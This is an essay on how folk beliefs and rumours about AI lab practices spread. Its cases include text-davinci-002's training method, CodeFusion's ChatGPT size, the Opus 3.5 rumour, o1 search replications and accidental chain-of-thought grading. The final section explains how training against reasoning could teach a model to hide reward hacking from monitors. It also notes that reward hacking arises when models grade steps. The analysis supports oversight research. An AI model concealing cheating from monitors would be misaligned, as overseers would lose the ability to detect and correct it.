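The conflict-of-interest rules would probably not keep the paper away from Omar. NeurIPS hides submissions from reviewers who have shared an affiliation with an author in the past three years, but Ruth has never worked at Omar's lab, and the rule does not cover papers that make claims about a reviewer's employer. Omar could ask the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, to reassign it. That would protect him, but the next reviewer might believe the false sentence.

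Omar could tell the area chair what he knows in a private comment, which the conference's software hides from the authors but not from senior organisers. But he would be revealing a trade secret to several people outside his company. NeurIPS also requires an area chair who relies on information from outside the written reviews to tell the authors what it was. This is a good rule, since authors should be able to answer the evidence against them, but it means the area chair would have to either ignore Omar's secret or disclose it to Ruth.

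He also cannot easily ask his employer for permission to correct her, because reviewers may not discuss a submission with anyone outside the review process. He could ask whether the lab would let him disclose the practice, without mentioning the paper, but he is unlikely to get an answer before the deadline.

Omar's best option is to write what a careful reviewer with no inside knowledge would write: "The paper gives no evidence that frontier labs do not already do this, and the conclusion depends on it. Please support the claim or remove it." The comment is true, and Ruth can respond without learning anything about his lab. He must not invent a flaw in her experiment to get the paper rejected.

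Even this objection can leak information if Omar uses it selectively. Suppose he challenges every unsupported claim about labs that he knows to be false, but only a fifth of those he knows to be true. An area chair who knows his habits and employer, and initially thinks Ruth's claim is as likely to be true as false, should conclude from his objection that the claim is false with probability 0.83. If he challenges all such claims, the area chair learns nothing from his objection about whether Ruth's is true. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names, so a careless hint could also reach a much wider audience.

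A similar problem arises if Ruth runs the filter after all, finds no effect and submits the result. NeurIPS expects a negative result to contradict a widely held belief. Omar's colleagues may have known for a year that filtering fails, so he might find the paper unsurprising. He should judge it against what researchers can read in public, because otherwise outsiders could never publish a result that a lab had kept to itself.

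Omar may also know that a claim is true. If his lab and its competitors had never added honest-machine stories, he might be inclined to accept Ruth's last sentence. He should still ask her for evidence, because her readers don't have the evidence he has.

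## How unsourced beliefs about lab practice form and spread

Suppose a reviewer asks Ruth how she knows that no frontier lab adds stories about honest machines to its training text. Two lab employees told her so, but she believed it before she asked them. She tries to find out where she got the idea. One colleague thinks he read it in a blog post, another thinks she heard it from Ruth, and a third says everybody knows it.

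A belief like this is a folk belief, meaning that many researchers hold it and none can trace it to a source. Hearsay differs because it comes from a particular speaker. When Buck wrote "I hear" about OpenAI's secrecy, he presumably knew who had told him and could ask how they knew, whereas Ruth's third colleague has nobody to ask.

Some folk beliefs start as hearsay, and people remember the claim but forget who made it. Others start as outsiders' guesses. Either kind may be true, but Ruth can't work out how much weight to give it, because a hundred people might believe it on the word of one engineer or with no inside source at all. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from August 2022, lists wrong beliefs that outsiders held about that lab.

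### How text-davinci-002 got the wrong training method

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. When janus asked it whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that there was no one answer. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, a term researchers had used for image-generating networks.

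*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), dated 8 November in Conjecture's copy, was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Eleven days later janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

RLHF had seemed a good explanation. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole range of things people write, so when many answers are possible, a pretrained model should spread its probability across them. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever answers score best, which can push a model towards a single one. janus also knew of models that had gone wrong in this way under RLHF. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, had described one that researchers there accidentally over-trained to write cheerful text, and which took every story it was given to a wedding party.

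These were decent reasons to think that RLHF can cause mode collapse, but much weaker reasons to think that OpenAI had used RLHF on this model, because other methods might have the same effect. Suppose janus thought a model would be this repetitive with probability 0.9 after RLHF and 0.1 after any other training. The model's repetitiveness would then favour RLHF by a likelihood ratio of 9. But if OpenAI's alternative to RLHF makes models this repetitive with probability 0.8, the ratio is only about 1.1. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that probability without knowing what the alternative was.

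OpenAI's publications made the mistake easy to make. In January 2022, the company announced its InstructGPT models, and its paper described training them with RLHF. Customers knew text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model, so they assumed the paper described it. But in a sidenote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the versions it offered customers used a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would explain in a later publication. janus found the sidenote only while writing the correction.

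In the months before the post, janus had talked to dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and none of them objected. The post thanks people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions, so a reader might reasonably have assumed that one of them would have caught an error in the title. janus had assumed the same, and wrote of perhaps having mistaken "not being contradicted by people who I assumed were in the know" for confirmation. As with Ruth's audience, silence was weak evidence if confidentiality kept the knowledgeable people quiet. Some of the people janus talked to may also have used "RLHF" loosely, or not known that it was wrong.

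janus corrected this unsourced belief by citing "multiple credible sources", but didn't name them, say how many there were or explain how they knew, so readers couldn't question them. The sidenote provided some independent support, but only for the claim that the method was different, and a slightly different method could still have been a kind of RLHF.

OpenAI settled most of this in an index of its models for researchers. Commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that, according to the index, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME. OpenAI had used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

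Even then, RLHF may have shaped text-davinci-002 indirectly. One commenter had asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models produced the top-rated samples. He answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models" and that probably very few came from models with only pretraining. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, but if some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned to imitate their outputs. Some researchers also count repeated fine-tuning on a model's own best outputs as reinforcement learning, so part of the disagreement is about what the term covers.

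### Who was to blame, and whether the error survived

More than two years later, a LessWrong post called *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (2025) revived the case (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). Its author had believed that OpenAI was generally honest about its research, and now considered this a clear case of lying. A commenter replied that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and the organisation had done little to clear things up, although individual researchers had. The author then asked for one example of someone who had read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the publication of the index.

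Nobody in the thread supplied one. That is good evidence that the documentation misled people, but it doesn't show that OpenAI meant to mislead them. OpenAI would have had little reason to write the sidenote if it wanted to hide the difference.

The thread also shows how quickly the details of such a case become unclear. The author dates the index to October 2022, but people commenting on janus's correction of 19 November described the index as new, and janus evidently hadn't seen it when writing the correction.

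janus left the body of the original post unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it blamed RLHF for the model's behaviour. Someone who arrives through a search engine and reads one paragraph in the middle will still find the old explanation. About fifty later posts and comments link to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the most recent from March 2026. A link doesn't mean that its author repeated the mistake, but some people did go on citing the post as evidence about RLHF, and at least one had to be corrected by a commenter.

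Published research seems to have done better. For *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), Hamilton asked three OpenAI models for 4,374 stories and found that the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote the most repetitive ones. Hamilton correctly wrote that text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF, and didn't test text-davinci-002. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how much variety a model loses at each stage of training, which avoids the question of what OpenAI did. It describes the loss of variety after instruction tuning as "a well-known anecdotal observation", which is true whether or not a lab used RLHF.

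Two papers are too few to show how common the error was elsewhere, but they do suggest that researchers and forum users were not reading the same things. More than a year after janus's post, Hamilton wrote that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had reported mode collapse in language models in the literature. That may have been right if the literature includes only formal papers. But researchers who don't read the forums will miss the corrections posted there as well as the mistakes.

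### CodeFusion and the 20 billion parameters

In October 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a preprint, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), about a small model that writes computer code. *CodeFusion* compared the model with much larger ones and gave ChatGPT's size as 20 billion parameters, a number OpenAI had never published. Many readers took it for an accidental leak, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and the authors could plausibly have known.

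"CodeFusion: A Pre-trained Diffusion Model for Code Generation" listed ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters. The researchers posted the paper on 26 October 2023 and withdrew it four days later. In the withdrawal notice, they called the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said they had no direct knowledge of it. They had taken it from a single online article and left out the citation.

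The missing citation made the number look more reliable than it was. If the paper had cited the article, readers could have opened it and asked how the journalist knew. Without a citation, they had to guess where the number came from, and because of where the authors worked, they could imagine it was inside information, which was an exciting explanation.

An author's affiliation is some evidence of access to inside information, but it is easy to overrate. Microsoft had more than 200,000 employees, and hardly any of them needed to know the size of ChatGPT to do their jobs. An author who did know would probably have had a duty not to publish it. So when a paper gives a number like this without comment, its authors may well have got it from the same public sources as everyone else.

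Singh and colleagues wanted to show that CodeFusion, with 75 million parameters, could match systems with between 350 million and 175 billion, and that conclusion still follows without the figure for ChatGPT's size. Authors and reviewers may check such a number less carefully because so little in the paper depends on it, while readers who care about OpenAI find it the most interesting thing in the paper.

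A few months later, Hamilton listed all three OpenAI models in the study at 175 billion parameters, almost nine times the CodeFusion figure. One of them was gpt-3.5-turbo, which the free version of ChatGPT then used. Hamilton attributed the descriptions of the models to OpenAI's documentation. But 175 billion is the size OpenAI published for the original GPT-3 in 2020, so Hamilton may have assumed that its successors were the same size. Someone who had read only one of the two papers could have cited its number with confidence.

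### The rumour about Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Another case is Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger relative of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic said it would release but never did. In late 2024, the company removed the language about Opus from its website. In a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2024), a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available models. Amodei, the chief executive, said the company still planned to release Opus but wouldn't commit to a date.

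People wondered whether Opus had failed. On 11 December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it "performed well". They said Anthropic had kept it private and used it to produce training data and score answers for the "new Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which made Sonnet much better without making it much more expensive to run. They gave no source for this account, and didn't say whether they had heard it from an insider or worked it out.

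The explanation made commercial sense, and other writers repeated it. Within about a week, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quoted the passage and called the article "particularly illuminating". The newsletter at least named SemiAnalysis, so readers could see where the claim came from.

In January 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* proposed that OpenAI had likewise built GPT-5 and kept it for internal use. The author called this "pure speculation" and said that no leak supported it. But one reader commented that the theory made a lot of sense, "especially given the parallels with Anthropic's Opus 3.5". The reader wrote "if true" about GPT-5 but used the Opus story as evidence without any such qualifier, though that story had no stated source either.

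At the end of that month, Amodei denied the rumour in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic had not used "a larger or more expensive model" in any way when training Sonnet. He added that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars.

This may not settle the question, because Anthropic had released two models under the same name, the first in June 2024 and an improved version in October. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calculated from Amodei's dates that the training took place between about January and April 2024. That fits the June model. Patel and colleagues had made their claim about the October model, which Anthropic could have improved with Opus after April. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet remained ahead of DeepSeek's model on many tests, and by then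 most people would have understood "Sonnet" to mean the October version, so he may have meant both.

Press coverage hid the ambiguity by turning Amodei's broad statement about an unspecified version of Sonnet into a denial of one specific rumour. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, he had dismissed speculation that Sonnet learned from synthetic data generated by unreleased models "such as Opus 3.5". His essay mentioned neither Opus nor synthetic data. The Decoder's reading is natural, since Willison had also seen rumours that Sonnet was a distilled version of Opus.

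### How much an interested party's denial is worth

There are good reasons to believe Amodei. He was in an excellent position to know how Anthropic had trained Sonnet, he made the statement under his own name, and many of his employees would have known if it was false.

Amodei also had an interest in denying the rumour. He was arguing that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and he used Sonnet's modest cost as evidence. If Sonnet had depended on a larger model, critics could have said he should count that model's cost too. But the rumour also flattered Anthropic, because it implied that Opus had worked and that the company was cleverly using it in private. By denying it, Amodei gave up a convenient explanation for why Opus had not been released.

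Suppose Ruth has read SemiAnalysis and thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic used Opus to improve the October version of Sonnet. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that Amodei would publish a denial like this if the story were false, since executives ignore most rumours. Her belief after reading the denial should depend on how likely he would be to publish it if the story were true.

| Ruth's view of the denial | Probability of the denial if the story is true | Ruth's belief afterwards |
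|---|---|---|
| He is usually honest and means both versions | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| He is less scrupulous and means both versions | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| He is usually honest but may mean only the June version | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| He would deny it whether or not it was true | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The 0.3 is an average that gives each reading of "Sonnet" an equal chance. If he meant only the June version, the probability that he would publish the denial is 0.5 whatever happened in October, because the denial would be honest either way. If he meant both versions, the probability is 0.1. In this example, not knowing which model he meant weakens the denial slightly more than the moderate distrust in the second row does. People who argue about whether to trust a chief executive may therefore be neglecting the easier question of what exactly he denied.

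Amodei gave outsiders no way to test his claim about Sonnet. When DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, they added an experiment on an older model so that less depended on their denial. Amodei would have found it hard to include an equivalent experiment in an essay about trade policy, and he had no referees asking for one.

### How a guess loses its qualifiers

Rumours about labs now spread in a fairly regular pattern. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how one might start with "leo", an X account with more than 34,000 followers and a reputation for reliable leaks. "Chubby", an account with more than 130,000 followers that collects AI news, then repeats the rumour. An investor, writer or chief executive speculates about Chubby's post, and other users add their own theories.

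By the end, Ruth may have seen the same claim from four people with leo as their common source. She may not know leo exists, because she follows only the chief executive.

One of the examples in Axios closely resembles the Opus story. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and an author of its article on Opus, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. About a day later, AI news accounts were sharing the theory with siren emojis. Patel may have had good reasons for it, but someone who sees only those posts can't tell whether he reported a fact or suggested a possibility.

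Real insiders can set off the same process without making any claim about what people come to believe. When an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, people began guessing when OpenAI would release its next Astra model, some of them using numerology. If one of those guesses had become a common belief, people might have remembered "someone at OpenAI" as its source.

The text-davinci-002 case also involved a lost qualifier, but no rumour account. OpenAI had written that its method was similar to the one in the paper but slightly different. Users dropped the "different" and came to believe that the model used the paper's method. People shorten claims when they repeat them, and qualifiers such as "we think", "in the June version" or "for small models" are usually the easiest part to leave out.

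### Claims that come back to their author

Ruth can also mistake her own words for confirmation. Her abstract said that 2 per cent is the most honest-machine text a lab would accept. Suppose a blogger repeats the figure and cites her. A graduate student reads the blog, joins a frontier lab, and a year later tells Ruth privately that labs wouldn't go above 2 per cent. She thinks a second insider has confirmed what the first told her, but the student got the figure from her abstract by way of the blog. He may sincerely believe he learned it at work.

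This is circular citation, in which a claim ends up supporting itself. None of the cases above is a proven example, though janus's may come close. janus noticed the same assumption about RLHF in tweets, articles and another LessWrong post, and apologised for contributing to a "misinformation cascade". Some of the people who repeated it may have picked it up from janus, but nobody can tell because conversations leave no record.

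Scientific papers do leave a record of how beliefs spread. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, through the medical literature. Many researchers thought that patients' muscles produced beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it damaged the muscles. Greenberg collected the English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed this belief and recorded which cited which.

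He found 242 papers joined by 675 citations, with 220,553 citation paths that supported the belief. A citation path is a route a reader can follow from one paper to another by looking up references. Paths multiply quickly because papers share sources. If three new papers each cite the same two reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments, 14 citations create 24 paths to the experiments. A reader who follows several of them will feel that the evidence is broad, even though there are only four experiments.

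Four early experimental papers had data that supported the belief and six had data that weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to this group. Greenberg called this citation bias. He also described amplification, in which papers with no data of their own spread the belief further, and invention, in which authors cited a hypothesis as fact. He found the same distortions in applications for government research grants, where some applicants used them to justify their requests.

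OpenAI's sidenote resembles one of the six neglected papers, since it was public, relevant and apparently almost unread. But Greenberg could trace each citation back to an experiment or find that there was none, which anyone studying beliefs about labs will be unable to do. For text-davinci-002, most of the network consisted of conversations, so a similar study could map only the small part that people wrote down.

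His study also covers one belief about one disease, which he chose because he suspected a problem. It shows that citation can build authority on thin evidence, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### When people cannot publish the correction

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a research community that tests one claim repeatedly. Each published result raises or lowers the community's confidence in the claim. If confidence rises high enough, the community accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it, and if confidence falls low enough, the community rejects it. In the simplest version of the model, researchers always publish positive results but publish negative ones only some of the time.

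Suppose experiments wrongly support a false claim 5 per cent of the time. If researchers publish every result, 19 out of 20 papers will contradict the claim and the community will soon reject it. If they publish all their positive results but only one in 20 of their negative ones, about half of the published papers will support it.

A reader who doesn't know about the missing results will badly misjudge such a literature. She will multiply her odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, for each positive paper and divide them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for each negative one. One paper of each kind therefore more than triples her odds, even though the claim is false. If she starts at even odds, six of each will leave her more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim is true.

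In a model by Nissen and colleagues, false claims often become accepted facts unless researchers publish enough of their negative results. Practices such as searching through data until something looks significant make this worse. The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that readers know about the missing results and allow for them.

Anyone can write that a lab probably uses a certain method, as many people did when they guessed that OpenAI's o1 searched through possible answers. An employee who knows that the guess is wrong usually can't reply, so outsiders see plenty of support for the belief and few corrections, even if everyone inside the lab would reject it. The missing replies distort the picture in much the same way as unpublished negative results do in research, although a blogger's guess is not an experiment with a known error rate.

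Nissen and colleagues also found that the community would separate true claims from false ones more easily if negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. Something similar happened to janus, whose belief about text-davinci-002 survived months of conversation. Once janus put it in a title, people with better information came forward within eleven days. Singh and colleagues withdrew their paper after four days. Both errors were unusually visible and concerned facts that somebody was willing to correct. If Ruth and her colleagues mention what "everybody knows" only over lunch, an insider who could correct them may never hear it.

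## What false beliefs about labs do to research

Omar's lab has been adding stories about honest machines to its training text for a year, while Ruth and her colleagues believe that no lab does this. Their mistake could do harm in three ways. Ruth may spend her grant on a method that a lab has already taken further than she can. A colleague who notices that the lab's models are unusually honest may wrongly attribute this to RLHF. And a safety researcher may argue that models become honest by themselves as they grow more capable, based on the false premise that nobody trains them on honesty directly.

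Researchers usually stop wasting effort once somebody publishes a better method. A mistaken explanation can last longer, as the belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF did, because the effect it explains is real. A safety argument's premise can become false without anyone outside the lab noticing.

### Why people thought o1 searched

The best documented case of misdirected effort concerns o1, the reasoning model OpenAI previewed in September 2024. Many outsiders believed it worked by tree search and that OpenAI had trained it with step-by-step rewards.

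A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Tree search adds a program that explores alternatives. The root of the tree is the problem to be solved, each branch is a possible reasoning step, and a path from the root to a tip is one complete attempt. If a solution takes ten steps and the program considers three options at each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 paths, so the program needs a way to choose which branches to explore further. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo, evaluates a move partly by playing the game out from it many times and counting the wins.

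Step-by-step rewards, usually called process rewards, can guide such a search or train the model directly. Suppose a model works through an equation in five steps and makes a sign error in the third. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the attempt scores 0. Process rewards might be 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which shows where the mistake is. But a person or another model has to grade every step.

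The belief began before o1 existed. In November 2023, press reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q\*, and outsiders guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A\*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Ai2, published his own hypothesis about Q\* and later applied it to o1. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he recalled that people were encouraged to think of search by talk of "self-play" in Q\*, by Noam Brown leading a team working on search at OpenAI, and by the way the company presented the launch. He had taken the company's communications and its employees' media appearances at face value, and concluded that OpenAI had used process rewards in training and that o1 chose each step from several candidates when it answered a question.

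An especially suggestive chart from OpenAI showed, side by side, o1's accuracy rising with the computing power used in training and with the computing power used to answer. OpenAI obviously controlled the amount of training, so readers assumed it could also control the amount of thinking, for example by making a search program explore more branches.

A reader of Lambert's newsletter had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same launch, because OpenAI had called o1 a model and not a system, and each sample of its reasoning was a single line of text with no parallel branches. Lambert's early posts then convinced this reader that search was "very possible" after all. The reader gave up a better reading of the evidence because a better-known expert had guessed differently.

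### What the replication papers tried

Research groups began trying to reproduce o1 almost at once. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) reported on their first four weeks in *O1 Replication Journey*. They studied eight examples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published, counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map how the model moved between ideas. The model kept reflecting and backtracking, which reminded them of a program searching a tree. They decided they needed a tree of reasoning steps and a process reward for each step.

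Words like "wait" were weak evidence of search, much as text-davinci-002's repetitiveness was weak evidence of RLHF. Training could have taught the model to write "wait" when an answer looked wrong, without any search program.

The group explored four ways to produce long reasoning for a model to learn from. They turned tree searches into text, let a model choose when to continue or backtrack, had one model criticise another, and considered recording how people solve problems. They then fine-tuned a small model on 327 examples that included wrong turns and corrections. On a standard mathematics test, it beat the same model trained on direct solutions by about 8 per cent.

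Qin and colleagues wrote in the body of their paper that their explanation of o1 was a hypothesis they lacked the evidence to verify. But in the abstract, they said they believed this method was the most crucial part of o1 that they had "successfully decoded". Their experiment supports the claim that wrong turns are useful training material for a small model. It gives no direct evidence about what made o1 good, so the abstract risks attributing o1's performance to a method the group had tested only on a different model.

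Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made a similar move in December in *Scaling of Search and Learning*. They write in the introduction that they "take search as a way to implement the thinking process of o1", because search improves with more computing power and had worked for AlphaGo. This is openly an assumption, but in the abstract it is part of an account of how "learning and search drive o1's advancement". Their roadmap uses search both to generate training data and to answer questions, though they warn that too much search when answering could make results worse.

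Other results showed that a successful replication reveals little about the original. In the second part of the same project, *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained an open model on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1. It solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A lead of one problem could easily be luck, but the model was clearly competitive with o1-preview, and building it had not required knowing how OpenAI trained o1.

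Huang and colleagues also complained that many groups were distilling from o1 without disclosing it. If they were right, this made the confusion worse, because a team that described an elaborate search method but got most of its gains from solutions copied from o1 would have seemed to confirm that search worked.

### Lambert's reversal and DeepSeek's evidence

In early December 2024, Lambert asked how OpenAI could have built o1 without process rewards or search at the answering stage. The suggestive chart required neither, since OpenAI could have asked the model each question many times, sorted the answers by length, and plotted the accuracy of each group. He now thought OpenAI had mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems and code that passes tests.

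Lambert was still inferring this from a public lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush and conversations with other outsiders, and he cited no confirmation from OpenAI. He also kept part of his old view, since he expected OpenAI to use other models to find the mistakes in failed attempts and suggest a next step.

DeepSeek supplied much better evidence in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company's researchers trained R1-Zero, the experimental model behind R1, by rewarding only correct final answers and the right format. They did not grade the intermediate steps or use tree search. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Suppose four are right and earn 1 point, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the algorithm gives each right answer a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training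 then makes the model more likely to write text like the right answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones.

According to the revised version of the paper, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers combined several answers to each problem. Its reasoning also grew longer during training, and it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when rechecking its work. Qin and colleagues had taken the same behaviour in o1 as a sign of tree search.

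DeepSeek had tried the alternatives early, perhaps first. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, retells the reasons DeepSeek gave for abandoning them. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether it was correct. Using a model to grade steps also invites reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task. Tree search failed partly because the researchers could not train a good enough model to guide it. They did not claim that either method would fail for everyone.

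R1-Zero showed that a developer can get o1-like reasoning from outcome rewards, but not that OpenAI had done so. A commenter on Lambert's December post suggested that a lab might search during training, rewrite the results as a single line of reasoning that starts badly and recovers, and train the model to imitate it. The finished model would then answer without searching.

OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of how o1 was trained. At the launch, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively and to correct its mistakes. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, but he didn't say which. OpenAI does not appear to have published o1's rewards or said whether search produced any of its training data. So o1 probably didn't search a tree while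 answering, but whether search played some part in its training remains unsettled.

### Whether the search work was wasted

In January 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that the field had until then been "staring at potentially misleading blog posts". He expected researchers to build on DeepSeek's recipe immediately, and they did. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the replications, mostly covering fine-tuning on long solutions and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. DeepSeek had kept its training data private, so groups built and published their own sets, which ranged from 817 examples to 1.4 million. They still had to guess about details, but DeepSeek had shown that the method worked.

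Much of the earlier work still kept its value. The finding by Qin and colleagues about wrong turns doesn't depend on how OpenAI trained o1. Tree search later proved useful too. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and the resulting small model averaged 62.95 per cent across six mathematics tests. The paper reports that this method needed less computing power than training for longer. If Ruth had spent the autumn of 2024 on tree search, she could have published her results as results about tree search, and by the deletion test she would have lost only the sentence saying that o1 works this way.

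We also can't blame the rumour for all the effort. Process rewards and tree search were already active research topics, and DeepSeek might well have tried both even if nobody had mentioned Q\*.

The greater harm may have come from everyone sharing the same guess. Suppose ten groups each think there is a 70 per cent chance that o1 uses search, and each can run only one project. If they all pick the likelier option, nobody tests plain outcome rewards. Each choice is sensible, but the field would do better with three groups on the less popular idea. Ruth could reasonably pick that idea even if she believed the rumour, because people would learn more from her result.

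Lambert recalled that outsiders had also heard competing rumours that o1 came from large-scale reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning on examples first, as R1-Zero did. They could not tell in advance which rumour to follow.

### The premise that labs do not grade the chain of thought

Researchers lost some months because of the o1 belief. A false premise about how labs treat a model's chain of thought could matter more, because companies use chains of thought to catch models that misbehave.

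In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the case for using an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning and flag signs that it intends to do harm. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They wrote that during reinforcement learning, chains of thought "are not directly supervised", and that training shapes them only through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

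The case depends on this because a model could otherwise learn to hide its cheating. Suppose a model in training cheats on a coding task and writes "Let's hack" in its reasoning. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, nothing discourages the model from writing that. If a grader also penalizes the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the words and keep cheating. A monitor reading the reasoning would then find nothing wrong.

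Korbak and colleagues described this as current practice that could change, and listed direct supervision among the threats. They also gave a second reason for hope, which is that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear there even if the model tends to conceal it.

Their description already had a public exception in DeepSeek's R1, which the paper cites as an example of a reasoning model. DeepSeek's researchers had written in January that they chose to apply their safety reward to R1's whole response, including the reasoning. They also chose to reward R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but made R1 slightly worse at its tasks. Anyone could have checked the description against DeepSeek's paper, though not against the practice of labs that published less.

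Anthropic's cases came out later. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three of them. The earliest concerned Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released two months before the position paper. Anthropic apparently had not decided whether to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the code that computes rewards. The error had also affected two earlier models.

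OpenAI then reported a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that some of the models that graded OpenAI's training runs had been able to read the reasoning. Webull reported that in August 2026 Anthropic published a further estimate for its next models.

| Model | How reasoning reached the reward | Share of training affected |
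|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Deliberate rewards for safety and for using one language | Safety reward in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage; language reward more widely |
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities at Anthropic | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early technical error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A later error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes |
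| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders could read the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts, perhaps in only part of training |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Accidental leakage | At least 2.7% of episodes |

So the premise was false as a general statement about leading models, but we can't determine from these shares alone how much harm the grading did. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It had replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model solved maths problems just as well, which suggests that the exact wording did not contain a hidden code. That test would not detect whether a model had learned to leave something out of its reasoning.

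OpenAI had two pieces of reassuring evidence. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer at Redwood Research said that this removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused, but that both results could mislead. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in every million, since 1.5 per cent of attempts were affected (the review gives ten times as many, apparently a slip). The average scores would hardly move, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

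Outsiders could not rule this out, because the answer depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total, which it keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer reported their claim as an assurance without evidence. Readers who trust OpenAI will find the case for safety stronger than readers who don't.

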